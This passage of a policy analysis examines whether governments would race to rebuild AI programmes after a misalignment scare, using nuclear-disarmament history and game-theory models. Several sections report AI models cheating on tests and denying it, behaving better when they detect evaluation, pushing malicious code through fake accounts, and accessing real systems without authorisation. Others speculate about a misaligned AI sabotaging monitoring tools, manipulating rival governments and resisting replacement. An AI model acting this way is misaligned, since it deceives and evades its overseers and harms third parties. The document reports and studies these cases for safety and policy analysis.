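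The rough estimates in the previous section suggest that AI rebuild times could differ by even more. A country with saved weights and 10,000 stored chips might need three months, and one with 500,000 chips but no weights might need ten. If they started on the same day, the country with the weights would have a national AI to itself for seven months.

**Facilities that can survive an attack**

An enemy can stop an armed submarine on patrol from firing only by finding and destroying it or its missiles. If the warheads are in a bunker, the missiles in a depot and the submarine in port, the enemy can attack any of them, or the roads between them. Schelling made the same objection to proposals for storing warheads away from missiles. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested putting the capacity to rebuild in deep tunnels, but Ford replied that the whole system has to survive,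 including the transport and communications that connect the tunnels.

Schell suggested that countries could scatter their weapons factories if rearmament began. He also wanted strict inspections to check that the factories were idle, so inspectors would have to know where they were. Perkovich and Acton point out that an enemy could use the same information to destroy the factories before anyone had time to scatter them. In an AI programme, engineers could copy the weights to a hundred hiding places in a day, but the chips would need buildings with large power supplies, and inspectors would know where those buildings were.

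Deterring cheats through readiness to rebuild depends on quick detection and a certain response, but governments sometimes prefer not to notice violations. Ford cites the former weapons inspector David Kay, who recalled that Allied inspectors between the world wars ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles, because acknowledging it would have forced unwelcome decisions on their governments. In Schell's world, governments would have to decide whether to bring back nuclear weapons. The analyst Peter Wilson wondered which American president would do that for anything short of an extraordinary threat, if it might set off rearmament around the world. A cheat that expected such hesitation would not be deterred.

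Drills are meant to help prevent a race to rebuild, and holding them regularly would make the response more believable. But inspectors would have to distinguish each drill from actual rebuilding, and a drill during a crisis could start a race.

Ford adds a problem that he thinks the literature has mostly overlooked. The threat to rebuild deters a government that wants nuclear weapons for an advantage over countries without them, but it does little to deter one that wants them for another reason, such as prestige or protection from a neighbour's larger army. Such a government might still want the bomb even if its neighbour got one too.

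Schell's threat, that if one side rebuilds its rival will too, could fail to stop either side in a misalignment scare. A government rebuilding to test or resist the shared AI would not be put off by the certainty that its rival would rebuild. It might even be relieved to have a second independent system checking the suspect one.

Mazarr, defending the system, thought it "highly unlikely" that countries would plan to launch weapons as fast as they could assemble them. Ford doubts that official plans would restrain a government whose enemy was about to end its brief monopoly. Another defender, the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair, argued that the first forces to return to alert would steady the rest of the process. Ford calls this a surprising concession because it implies that ready weapons are more stable than dismantled ones. Even so, he does not reject Schell's idea. Civil nuclear technology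 is giving more countries the means to build a bomb whatever the nuclear powers decide, and he thinks deliberate readiness may be the "least worst" option for a country that has given up its weapons.

### Would a slower rebuild be safer?

Perkovich and Acton assume that disarmed countries would keep some ability to rearm. Opposition parties would attack any government that gave it up, weapons laboratories would lobby to stay open, and once one country insisted on keeping it, the rest would follow or refuse to disarm. They note that South Africa avoided such a debate by disarming in secret.

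After nuclear disarmament, a country could keep a "virtual arsenal", which it could turn into weapons within weeks, or a "surge capability", which would take months. A virtual arsenal might do more to deter cheating and to reassure allies who had relied on the country's protection. But a leader who wanted to show resolve in a crisis could order the first steps towards rearmament, and a rival might respond by racing to catch up. Michael Quinlan, a British defence expert, concluded that a world in which a few countries kept modest arsenals would be safer in the long run than one with only virtual arsenals.

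A slower rebuild leaves more time to notice it and to try diplomacy or sanctions before it succeeds. However, it also gives the faster country a longer lead. If one country needs 20% less time than another, its lead is about six days when the slower country takes a month and more than ten weeks when it takes a year. Slowing everyone down therefore helps only if detection is good enough to use the extra time, or if the countries rebuild at nearly the same rate.

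Rebuilding would probably get slower anyway as skilled people retired. Perkovich and Acton suggest that weapons programmes could hasten this loss of skill by ending recruitment some years before disarmament and keeping just enough staff to look after the last warheads. Governments could monitor what former weapons scientists published, and oblige citizens to report violations. The factory workers who had made the parts would be harder to track, and closer surveillance of either group would intrude on their privacy. The loss of tacit knowledge would remove one source of unequal rebuild times, but only after decades.

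### Bollfrass: a few weapons would not be decisive

Alex Bollfrass, then at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attacked the last step of Schelling's argument. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) accused Schelling of assuming that a country with a handful of nuclear weapons could rule the world as long as no other country had any. Drawing on the writer Ward Wilson, he argued that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that destroying cities has never won a war, and that a small arsenal is not much use for defeating armies. In the American Civil War, Union troops burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded.

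Bollfrass also thought that a disarmed world would have better ways to respond to a violation than a race. The major powers would already have agreed to attack any violator swiftly with conventional weapons. Only the United States and Russia could plausibly hide enough material to stay close to a weapon. Neither would have disarmed unless their relations had greatly improved, so their governments would fear each other less and would weigh the disadvantages before rearming.

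The American monopoly after 1945 gives his main point some support. For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. The weapons also did not prevent the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, when the American stockpile was around 50 bombs. But American intelligence did not expect a Soviet bomb until the early or mid-1950s, whereas the winner of Schelling's race to rebuild would know that its monopoly would last only weeks.

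The example of Atlanta also doesn't quite answer Schelling's argument. The winner in his account only has to destroy a few factories, or frighten a government into opening them to its agents, rather than defeat an army, and a handful of weapons might be enough. Conventional enforcement is doubtful too. Ford cites RAND analysts who could imagine a prompt military response to a violation by a country like North Korea, but hardly to one by China or Russia.

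Bollfrass's argument about politics is stronger. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, likewise argue that better relations lead to military restraint, which improves relations further. They warn that the process also works in reverse, and nothing guarantees that relations good enough to produce a disarmament treaty will last as long as the treaty does. They quote former US senator Sam Nunn, one of the statesmen whose appeal prompted Schelling's article, on the questions that abolition leaves open, including how to ensure that nobody remakes the weapons in a crisis.

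### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

No two nuclear powers have disarmed and then raced to rebuild. The closest case on record is a pause in nuclear testing that began in late 1958, after a rush to finish tests. The United States exploded more than 70 devices that year and the Soviet Union 36. American and British testing stopped at the end of October, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. The pause had no treaty and no inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first.

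The Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume nuclear testing. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov objected in a note that this would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the other guests. Meanwhile, the United States was letting its own preparations lapse. On 16 August, 16 days before the first of the new Soviet tests, the US Air Force shut down the unit that supported atmospheric tests.

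| Test series | First test | Days after first Soviet test | Tests in series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, 1961 | 1 September 1961 | 0 | 57 |
| American, almost all underground | 15 September 1961 | 14 | 44 |
| Soviet, 1962 | 2 February 1962 (most from August) | 154 | 78 |
| American, mostly atmospheric | 25 April 1962 | 236 | 31 |

The United States could test underground within two weeks because it had a suitable site in Nevada. Atmospheric tests of large weapons required ships, aircraft, instruments and a Pacific island base, and took almost eight months to organise. By then the Soviet Union had exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons. The 31 tests in the American series that began in April had a combined yield of 38 megatons.

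Much of this fits Schelling's account. One side prepared in secret while the other relied on the pause, and after one side resumed testing, both tested faster than before the pause. The Soviet leadership also went ahead although it must have expected the United States to follow, which counts against Schell. Soviet leaders may have wanted something that an American response would not take away, since the tests began less than three weeks after work started on the Berlin Wall and a 50-megaton explosion was a show of strength whether or not the Americans responded.

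But the United States had not done what Schell recommended. It had the knowledge and the laboratories but had not kept an atmospheric testing force ready, so its response was certain but slow. President Kennedy considered keeping such a force ready during another pause and rejected the idea. In a television address in March 1962, he said that good scientists would not spend years preparing for an experiment that might never happen, and that laboratories could not stay on permanent standby. He also ruled out another moratorium without inspection.

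Within 18 months his government adopted a version of the policy he had called impossible. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground. In return for supporting it, the American military chiefs demanded four safeguards, including the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The United States kept aircraft and a base on Johnston Island in the Pacific for this purpose, and Congress funded the base's role until 1993.

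Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever broke the 1963 test ban treaty by resuming atmospheric tests. This is weak evidence for Schell's view that readiness to rebuild keeps the peace. Underground testing was still legal, so either country had less to gain by cheating than in 1961, and atmospheric explosions are hard to hide.

The moratorium provides the least evidence about the final step in Schelling's argument. The Soviet Union did not use its head start to attack or coerce anyone, but the United States already had over 20,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500. Eight months of extra testing could not overturn that balance, as Kahn's reasoning about small violations would predict. Kennedy was more worried about what would happen if the Soviet Union held another series of tests and the West still did nothing.

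### When a short head start would be decisive

Schelling's argument holds only if a head start of weeks or months is enough for the leader to stop its rival from catching up, while Schell's holds only if the rival can catch up whatever the leader does. Which of them is right therefore depends on the weapon and on the forces that both sides still have. Unlike Schelling's disarmed powers, a country that had dismantled its AI programme but kept its nuclear arsenal could still retaliate if it lost the race and the winner bombed its data centres. A winner would be more likely to try sabotage through computer networks, which is easier to deny. Its new AI might be good at this, and could perhaps delay the rival's rebuild for months.

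A lead in AI could also grow in a way that a lead in bombs does not, because an AI can help to develop its successor, while having ten bombs does little to help a country build an eleventh. How much the lead would grow depends heavily on the number of chips. By the fivefold rule in the previous section, a three-month head start on 1% of a country's former chips would yield only about four days of progress at the old pace, and its rival would probably have time to respond, as Schell expected. If the country had instead seized enough of the shared AI's chips to match its old programme, it would make the full three months of progress, and Schelling's fear would be much harder to dismiss.

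## When a misalignment scare would start a race

On the afternoon of the audit in the opening scenario, each government can either wait while engineers from both countries try to repair the shared AI or order its old programme to restart. Neither knows what the other has chosen, so each government's decision depends on what it stands to gain or lose in each case and on how far it trusts the other to wait.

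### A model of the choice

Four outcomes are possible. Each has a payoff, a number that is higher when the outcome is better for the government making the choice:

| | Rival waits | Rival rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | C | S |
| Government rebuilds | T | R |

If the government thinks the rival will wait with probability p, its average payoff from waiting is p × C + (1 − p) × S, and its average payoff from rebuilding is p × T + (1 − p) × R. Suppose it would rather repair the AI jointly than rebuild alone (C > T), and would rather race than be left behind (R > S). Waiting is then at least as good as rebuilding when

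p ≥ (R − S) ÷ ((R − S) + (C − T))

R − S is what a government loses by waiting if its rival rebuilds, and C − T is what it loses by rebuilding if its rival waits. The government therefore needs more confidence that its rival will wait when R − S is large, and less when C − T is large.

| Case | C | T | R | S | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
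| Being left behind is worse | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 75% |
| A fast answer is possible | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Rebuilding alone beats joint repair | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |

The payoffs are invented, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter. In the last row, a government would rebuild even if it were certain that its rival would wait, so inspections and promises would not change its mind. In the other rows, both governments will wait if they trust each other enough. Otherwise they will race, although both would have preferred the repair.

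Suspicion about the rival's motives can be enough to start a race. Suppose two governments both prefer repair, but each needs to be 75% confident that the other will repair before it does so itself. One thinks there is a 30% chance that the other has the payoffs in the last row and will rebuild whatever happens. Its confidence can't exceed 70%, so it rebuilds. If the other government can follow this reasoning, it will expect a rebuild and start its own.

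### Fast rebuilding reassures one side and alarms the other

A government that could restore its old model within weeks of discovering a rival's rebuild would lose little by waiting. Its S would be close to R, as in the third row, so waiting would make sense even if it thought the rival would probably cheat. Schell hoped a disarmed world would work this way, whereas Schelling in effect expected a very low S, because the winner of the race would stop the loser from finishing.

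The rival would regard that same speed as a threat, because it could fall behind sooner and with less warning. Its own S would therefore fall, and it might need 75% confidence instead of 50%.

Speed also makes rebuilding alone more rewarding, because the lead arrives earlier. If T rises from 3 to 3.8, a government with an S of 0.9 needs to be 33% confident that its rival will wait, instead of 9%, and one with an S of 0 needs to be 83% confident instead of 50%. A short breakout time can therefore make the government that has it more or less willing to wait, but it always makes the rival less willing.

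If both sides can rebuild quickly, each can safely wait only if it would notice the other's rebuild early enough to respond. If only one side can rebuild quickly, the slower side is more likely to start the race because it needs the head start.

A government can also raise S by making itself harder to hurt, without preparing to rebuild. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving an adversary's AI-enabled attacks, whoever leads in AI. In the model, a country that could survive coming second would need less trust in its rival.

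### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Game theorists call the choice a trust dilemma when each side does better by holding off if the other holds off, and by rebuilding if the other rebuilds. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rebuilding no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rebuilt. Much of the literature on AI races is a dispute over which of these two dilemmas describes the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.

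Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states face a trust dilemma. People who want their country to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts this assumption and argues that it also implies three dangers. A system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic for the state that built it if that state lost control. Rivals would have strong reasons to attack the project before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, a few people would control the system and could overthrow their own country's democracy. A government that believed all this should prefer that nobody build the system, and would race only if it expected others to.

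Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, read in the order that fits their text, are C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. By the formula above, a government with these payoffs should wait if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will wait. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

Another example in the same paper has a very different threshold. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as equally disastrous. It therefore builds. If a disaster scores 0 and safety scores 1, the payoffs are C = 1, T = 0.9, R = 0.9 and S = 0, and the United States would need to be 90% sure that China would wait. This is also a trust dilemma, so the amount of trust required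 can vary widely between trust dilemmas. Katzke and Futerman write that the threshold falls as the gap between joint restraint and a race widens, but in the formula the gap that lowers it is C − T, which is only 0.1 here.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability, so each country does as little as it can. The premise is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a later one. A misalignment scare undermines this, because the suspect AI is already running both countries' supply chains.

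RAND researchers have studied both racing and cooperation between states. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compare strategies for states with different beliefs about the costs of a race and how soon it will end. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating risks, such as misalignment, to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. The dispute over whether states would race or cooperate is therefore largely about how large the shared danger is compared with the benefit of winning.

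### When the shared danger is large enough

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the danger would have to be. In their model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose to pause or race. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be ruinous for both. They express the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

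The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest in which both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. The left column gives the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Leader's chance of winning | Lost control costs 2 times a safe win | Lost control costs 4 times a safe win |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause if they trust each other |
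| 80% | Both race | Both pause |
| 95% | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |

If the states are evenly matched, a cost below about 1.6 makes a race the only stable outcome. At a cost of 2 they can agree to pause, but the agreement fails if one side has a moderate lead. The laggard tries to catch up because it is likely to lose otherwise, and the leader cannot safely ignore it. A leader with a 95% chance of winning can ignore the laggard, which then races alone.

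After a settlement, hidden chips or weights could easily give one power a moderate lead. The two powers might not know which of them was ahead, and Roussel and colleagues suspect that this uncertainty would make a pause easier to sustain. But a government that had given up everything might well assume it was behind.

Doubt about whether the goal can be reached also favours restraint. If the evenly matched states in the model are twice as uncertain about whether superintelligence is possible, the cost at which they can agree to pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. States rebuilding an old system would not have that doubt, at least until they tried to build something more advanced.

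A scare that raised the perceived cost of losing control from 2 to 4 would prevent the race in the middle row and stop the laggard in the bottom one. The model assumes that both states perceive the same cost, but a scare might frighten one government far more than the other. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work.

### Rebuilding for protection

Even a peaceful government might want its own AI to examine the shared system, defend its computer networks or keep essential services going while engineers switched the shared system off. If this protection adds 0.5 to the value of rebuilding in the starting case, whether or not the rival rebuilds, T rises to 3.5 and R to 1.5. The government will then wait only if it is at least 75% confident that the rival will wait, up from 50%. If the protection is worth more than 1, the government will rebuild whatever it expects the rival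 to do.

The rival would struggle to recognise such a rebuild as defensive. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that arms control is poorly suited to AI because AI's civilian and military uses are closely entangled and often functionally identical. Inspectors trying to tell them apart would have to see a country's military and economic secrets.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detecting a project to build superintelligence, because it would need the largest data centres and would stand out from ordinary commercial AI. That might help a government detect a rebuild, but not determine its purpose. A model good enough to find hidden flaws in the shared AI's code could also find them in the rival's air defences. The size of the project gives some indication of its purpose, since questioning an old model takes only a few dozen chips, but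 a bid for supremacy might also begin with that many.

A purely defensive rebuild could therefore start a race between two governments that both wanted the repair to succeed. Each would see the other's precautions as confirming its fears. MIRI describes a similar failure in its proposal for a halt to superintelligence. Governments that have their own chips and are not certain they can stop a violator may abandon the agreement and join the race.

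Michael Mazarr, the defence analyst who favoured a version of Schell's system, has also written about how hard it would be to judge a rival's progress in AI. His paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes an earlier essay in which he and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" if states threatened to attack each other's AI projects. There would be no obvious threshold at which to act, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr thinks the danger is manageable, because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. This is less reassuring after a dismantling, when a country that had saved its weights could regain an advanced AI in a single step.

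A government that believed it was losing a race might enter a military conflict as well as rebuild. Katzke and Futerman cite war games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. The players were not governments, but the result gives a rebuilding state another reason to hide its work, and secrecy would make its intentions look worse.

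### Losing the shared monitor

In the opening scenario, the shared AI also helps to police the settlement. A misalignment scare would therefore give both governments reason to doubt its monitoring just when each most wanted to know what the other was doing.

Suppose that the shared AI would detect 80% of rebuilds and never raise a false alarm. A government that was otherwise 70% confident that its rival was waiting could take the absence of an alarm as good news, and its confidence would rise to 92%:

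0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.92

If this government needed 75% confidence to hold off rebuilding, it would wait as long as it trusted the monitor. Once it stopped trusting the monitor, its confidence would drop back to 70% and it would rebuild, even though nothing about its rival had changed.

Human inspectors could continue working, but they might have come to rely on the AI. After four years of a settlement, the shared AI might have written much of the software they used to count chips and read power meters. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports a small precedent, in which developers used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the tools for evaluating those same models. A misaligned model could have sabotaged those tools.

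Its old records would be doubtful too. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding what they have done, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence. But he recommends that investigators treat everything a possibly hostile AI produces as untrusted, and protect the systems that record its behaviour as critical infrastructure. Two governments that had not done this before the scare would be unable to tell afterwards which records were reliable.

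A misaligned AI might also play the two governments against each other. It would be in contact with both and would know a great deal about what each feared. It could start a race without convincing either government that the other was rebuilding. If a government would hold off only while it was at least 75% confident that the other was not rebuilding, and it was 77% confident, a few ambiguous reports of missing chips might be enough to make it start. The AI could send each government different reports, and the two might not compare them.

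A misaligned AI would not necessarily want a race. Two governments competing with each other would focus less on repairing it, and might even ask it for help. But each would be building a system that could expose or replace it. An AI that feared replacement might try to keep both governments calm, so they could trust its reassurances no more than its warnings. This is speculative, though in the *AI 2027* scenario two national AIs hide a bargain from the governments they serve.

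### How clear would the evidence be?

The auditors in the opening scenario find that the shared AI behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar finding for a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In a test that allowed cheating, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the test measured behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

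The results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. In a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2's answers seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the grading software had flagged the model by mistake. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

Other 2026 evidence is just as hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that wonders about this may be planning to deceive its testers, or it may only have noticed that it is in a test.

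cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's own audits of the same model. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's reviewing software linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Auditors may also find it harder to get good evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning to carry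 out.

**The July 2026 incident**

An incident during AISI's own testing gives some idea of how a joint investigation might go. In a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Nobody was harmed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

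The model had often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the incident in simulation and found that the model gave invalid justifications for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

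People would disagree about which misbehaviour counts as misalignment. The LessWrong post *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* considers misbehaviour caused by false beliefs that a model does not correct in response to evidence. Two teams of auditors could agree on everything a shared AI had done and still disagree about whether it had pursued its own aims or misunderstood its situation. A government that relied heavily on the AI would have a reason to prefer the explanation that it had misunderstood.

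AISI and Anthropic analysed the incident separately. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have detected that they were being tested. Rival governments would face the same problem after a repair, because an AI that had learned to recognise the auditors' tests could produce the same results as a repaired one.

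The investigation also took almost three months, from July, when AISI identified the incident, to 23 October, when the two organisations published their analyses. They were cooperating, and neither feared that the other would use the delay to gain an advantage. By the rough estimates for an AI rebuild, a state with saved weights and 10,000 stored chips would need three months to restore its old model. If a government waited for a similar verdict on the shared AI, its rival could finish rebuilding before the verdict arrived.

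Even counting the incidents can take months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, after being told they were in a simulation with no internet connection. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A shared AI used by two governments for four years would leave far more records, and each government might suspect the other of withholding some.

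In the collection on the AI race, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and intentions is more dangerous than the arrival of a powerful AI. A slow investigation would create such a period. But investigators who hurried might clear a dangerous system, or condemn a safe one and start a race over a false alarm.

### Why a scare might stop a race

The same evidence gives both governments a reason not to rebuild. If their best researchers, working together without a deadline, produced an AI that nobody trusts, a national team using similar methods in a hurry is unlikely to do better.

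Misbehaviour is also common across today's models, so a new national system could easily have the same fault. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitoring software may have missed some cases. Järviniemi and colleagues found that other companies' models had problems similar to those of Mythos 5.

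After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By the start of October it was able to resume most of its evaluations. AISI had no rival that could have exploited the pause, so the example shows only that an institution may respond to an AI scare with caution.

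Katzke and Futerman's example of the United States and China can be adapted to show how much caution a scare might produce. Suppose that a government which rebuilds always finishes in time to protect itself, but has a probability r of losing control of its new AI. It regards losing control and being left behind as equally disastrous. The formula then simplifies:

confidence needed to wait = 1 − r

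If r is 10%, the government needs to be 90% sure that its rival will wait. If the scare raises its estimate of r to 40%, it needs to be only 60% sure. Governments can therefore tolerate more doubt about each other after a scare, as long as the scare makes them fear the AI they would build.

They would also be frightened of the shared AI. Let m be the probability that it causes a disaster during the repair, and suppose that a national AI would prevent this. If r is greater than m, the formula becomes:

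confidence needed to wait = (1 − r) ÷ (1 − m)

With r at 40% and m at 20%, the government needs 75% confidence about the rival to justify waiting, which cancels half of the reduction from 90% to 60%. If m is also 40%, the government would need to be certain about the rival, and if m is higher still, even certainty would not justify waiting. If a national AI would offer no protection against the shared AI, m affects both options equally and the threshold returns to 60%.

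A misalignment scare thus pushes governments towards a race when they think that leaving the shared AI in place is riskier than building another. They would disagree about this partly because some had secretly kept old models. A government with a hidden copy of a model that it had used for years without trouble might put r at only a few per cent. One that had deleted everything would have to train a new model in a hurry and should put r much higher. The government that cheated would therefore be more likely to start the race, and the honest one might have to choose between falling behind and using an AI that it had good reason to fear.

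The value of m depends largely on whether the two powers can manage without the shared AI for a while. If engineers can switch it off during the investigation, and ministries and supply chains can run on older software, the AI can do little harm and both sides can wait. If shutting it down would cut off food or electricity, both governments would have to keep relying on a system they distrusted, and a national replacement would look much more attractive.

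## Whether a rebuild could be detected and answered in time

Whether a government can safely wait during a scare depends on this test:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the rival's lead becomes decisive

Verification takes more than collecting evidence, because inspectors who found every violation two years late would not protect anyone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty to cut strategic nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation would matter, and having countermeasures ready in time.

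### Gan's model of a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies this test to a pause in AI development. In Gan's model, two countries, one six months ahead of the other, stop improving their most advanced AI but keep their AI models and chips. The main danger is that the follower secretly resumes work and overtakes the leader while the leader is still paused.

The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount each month. It also learns from the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Once the leader stops:

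catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × G ÷ a

G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio u compares the follower's initial progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research.

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn, so catching up takes longer than the six-month lead suggests. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate that it takes about 12 months, which corresponds to a u of 3.9 and a δ of about 13% in the formula. In a fuller version of the model, where better AI also speeds up research, δ is 10.6% and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

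Both countries keep building chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips to use. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, even though neither country's AI has improved.

### How much monitoring would deter a cheat

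Gan then asks whether both countries would accept enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Each country has the same four payoffs as in the earlier model of the choice between waiting and rebuilding. In his example, a country gets 3.2 (T) from an unanswered secret advance, 2.5 (C) from mutual restraint, 1.0 (R) from a race, and 0.6 (S) from waiting while its rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

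Let m be the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating. If m is 0.1, they would take ten months on average to expose a secret programme. Let w be the response window, which for a cheating follower is its catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work. The chance that inspectors expose the programme within the window is 1 − e^(−m × w). A cheat that they expose ends up in a race, worth R, and one that they miss gets T. Cheating does not pay if

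m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln((T − R) ÷ (C − R))

The quantity ξ (xi) measures how tempting it is to cheat. In the example, it is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032.

In the example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, which is 6.89 months when calculated without rounding.

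| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race, which has a payoff of 1.

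The date depends heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. Gan points out that in his simulation the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the final milestone first, so being overtaken matters only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead.

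Deterrence in this sense is also a weak guarantee. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would expose a cheat within the window only 32% of the time. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start would raise this to only 49%. These odds may deter a government that weighs gains against losses as the model assumes, but a frightened government that went ahead anyway would probably succeed.

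### Applying the model to two dismantled programmes

Gan also considers countries that are equally advanced. Any secret progress then puts the cheat ahead at once, so the window as defined above is zero and no amount of monitoring would deter it. He therefore supposes that a lead becomes decisive only when it reaches a certain size, Δ, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. After d months of the pause:

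window = (1 ÷ γ) × ln(1 + (e^(γ × Δ) − 1) × e^(−γ × d))

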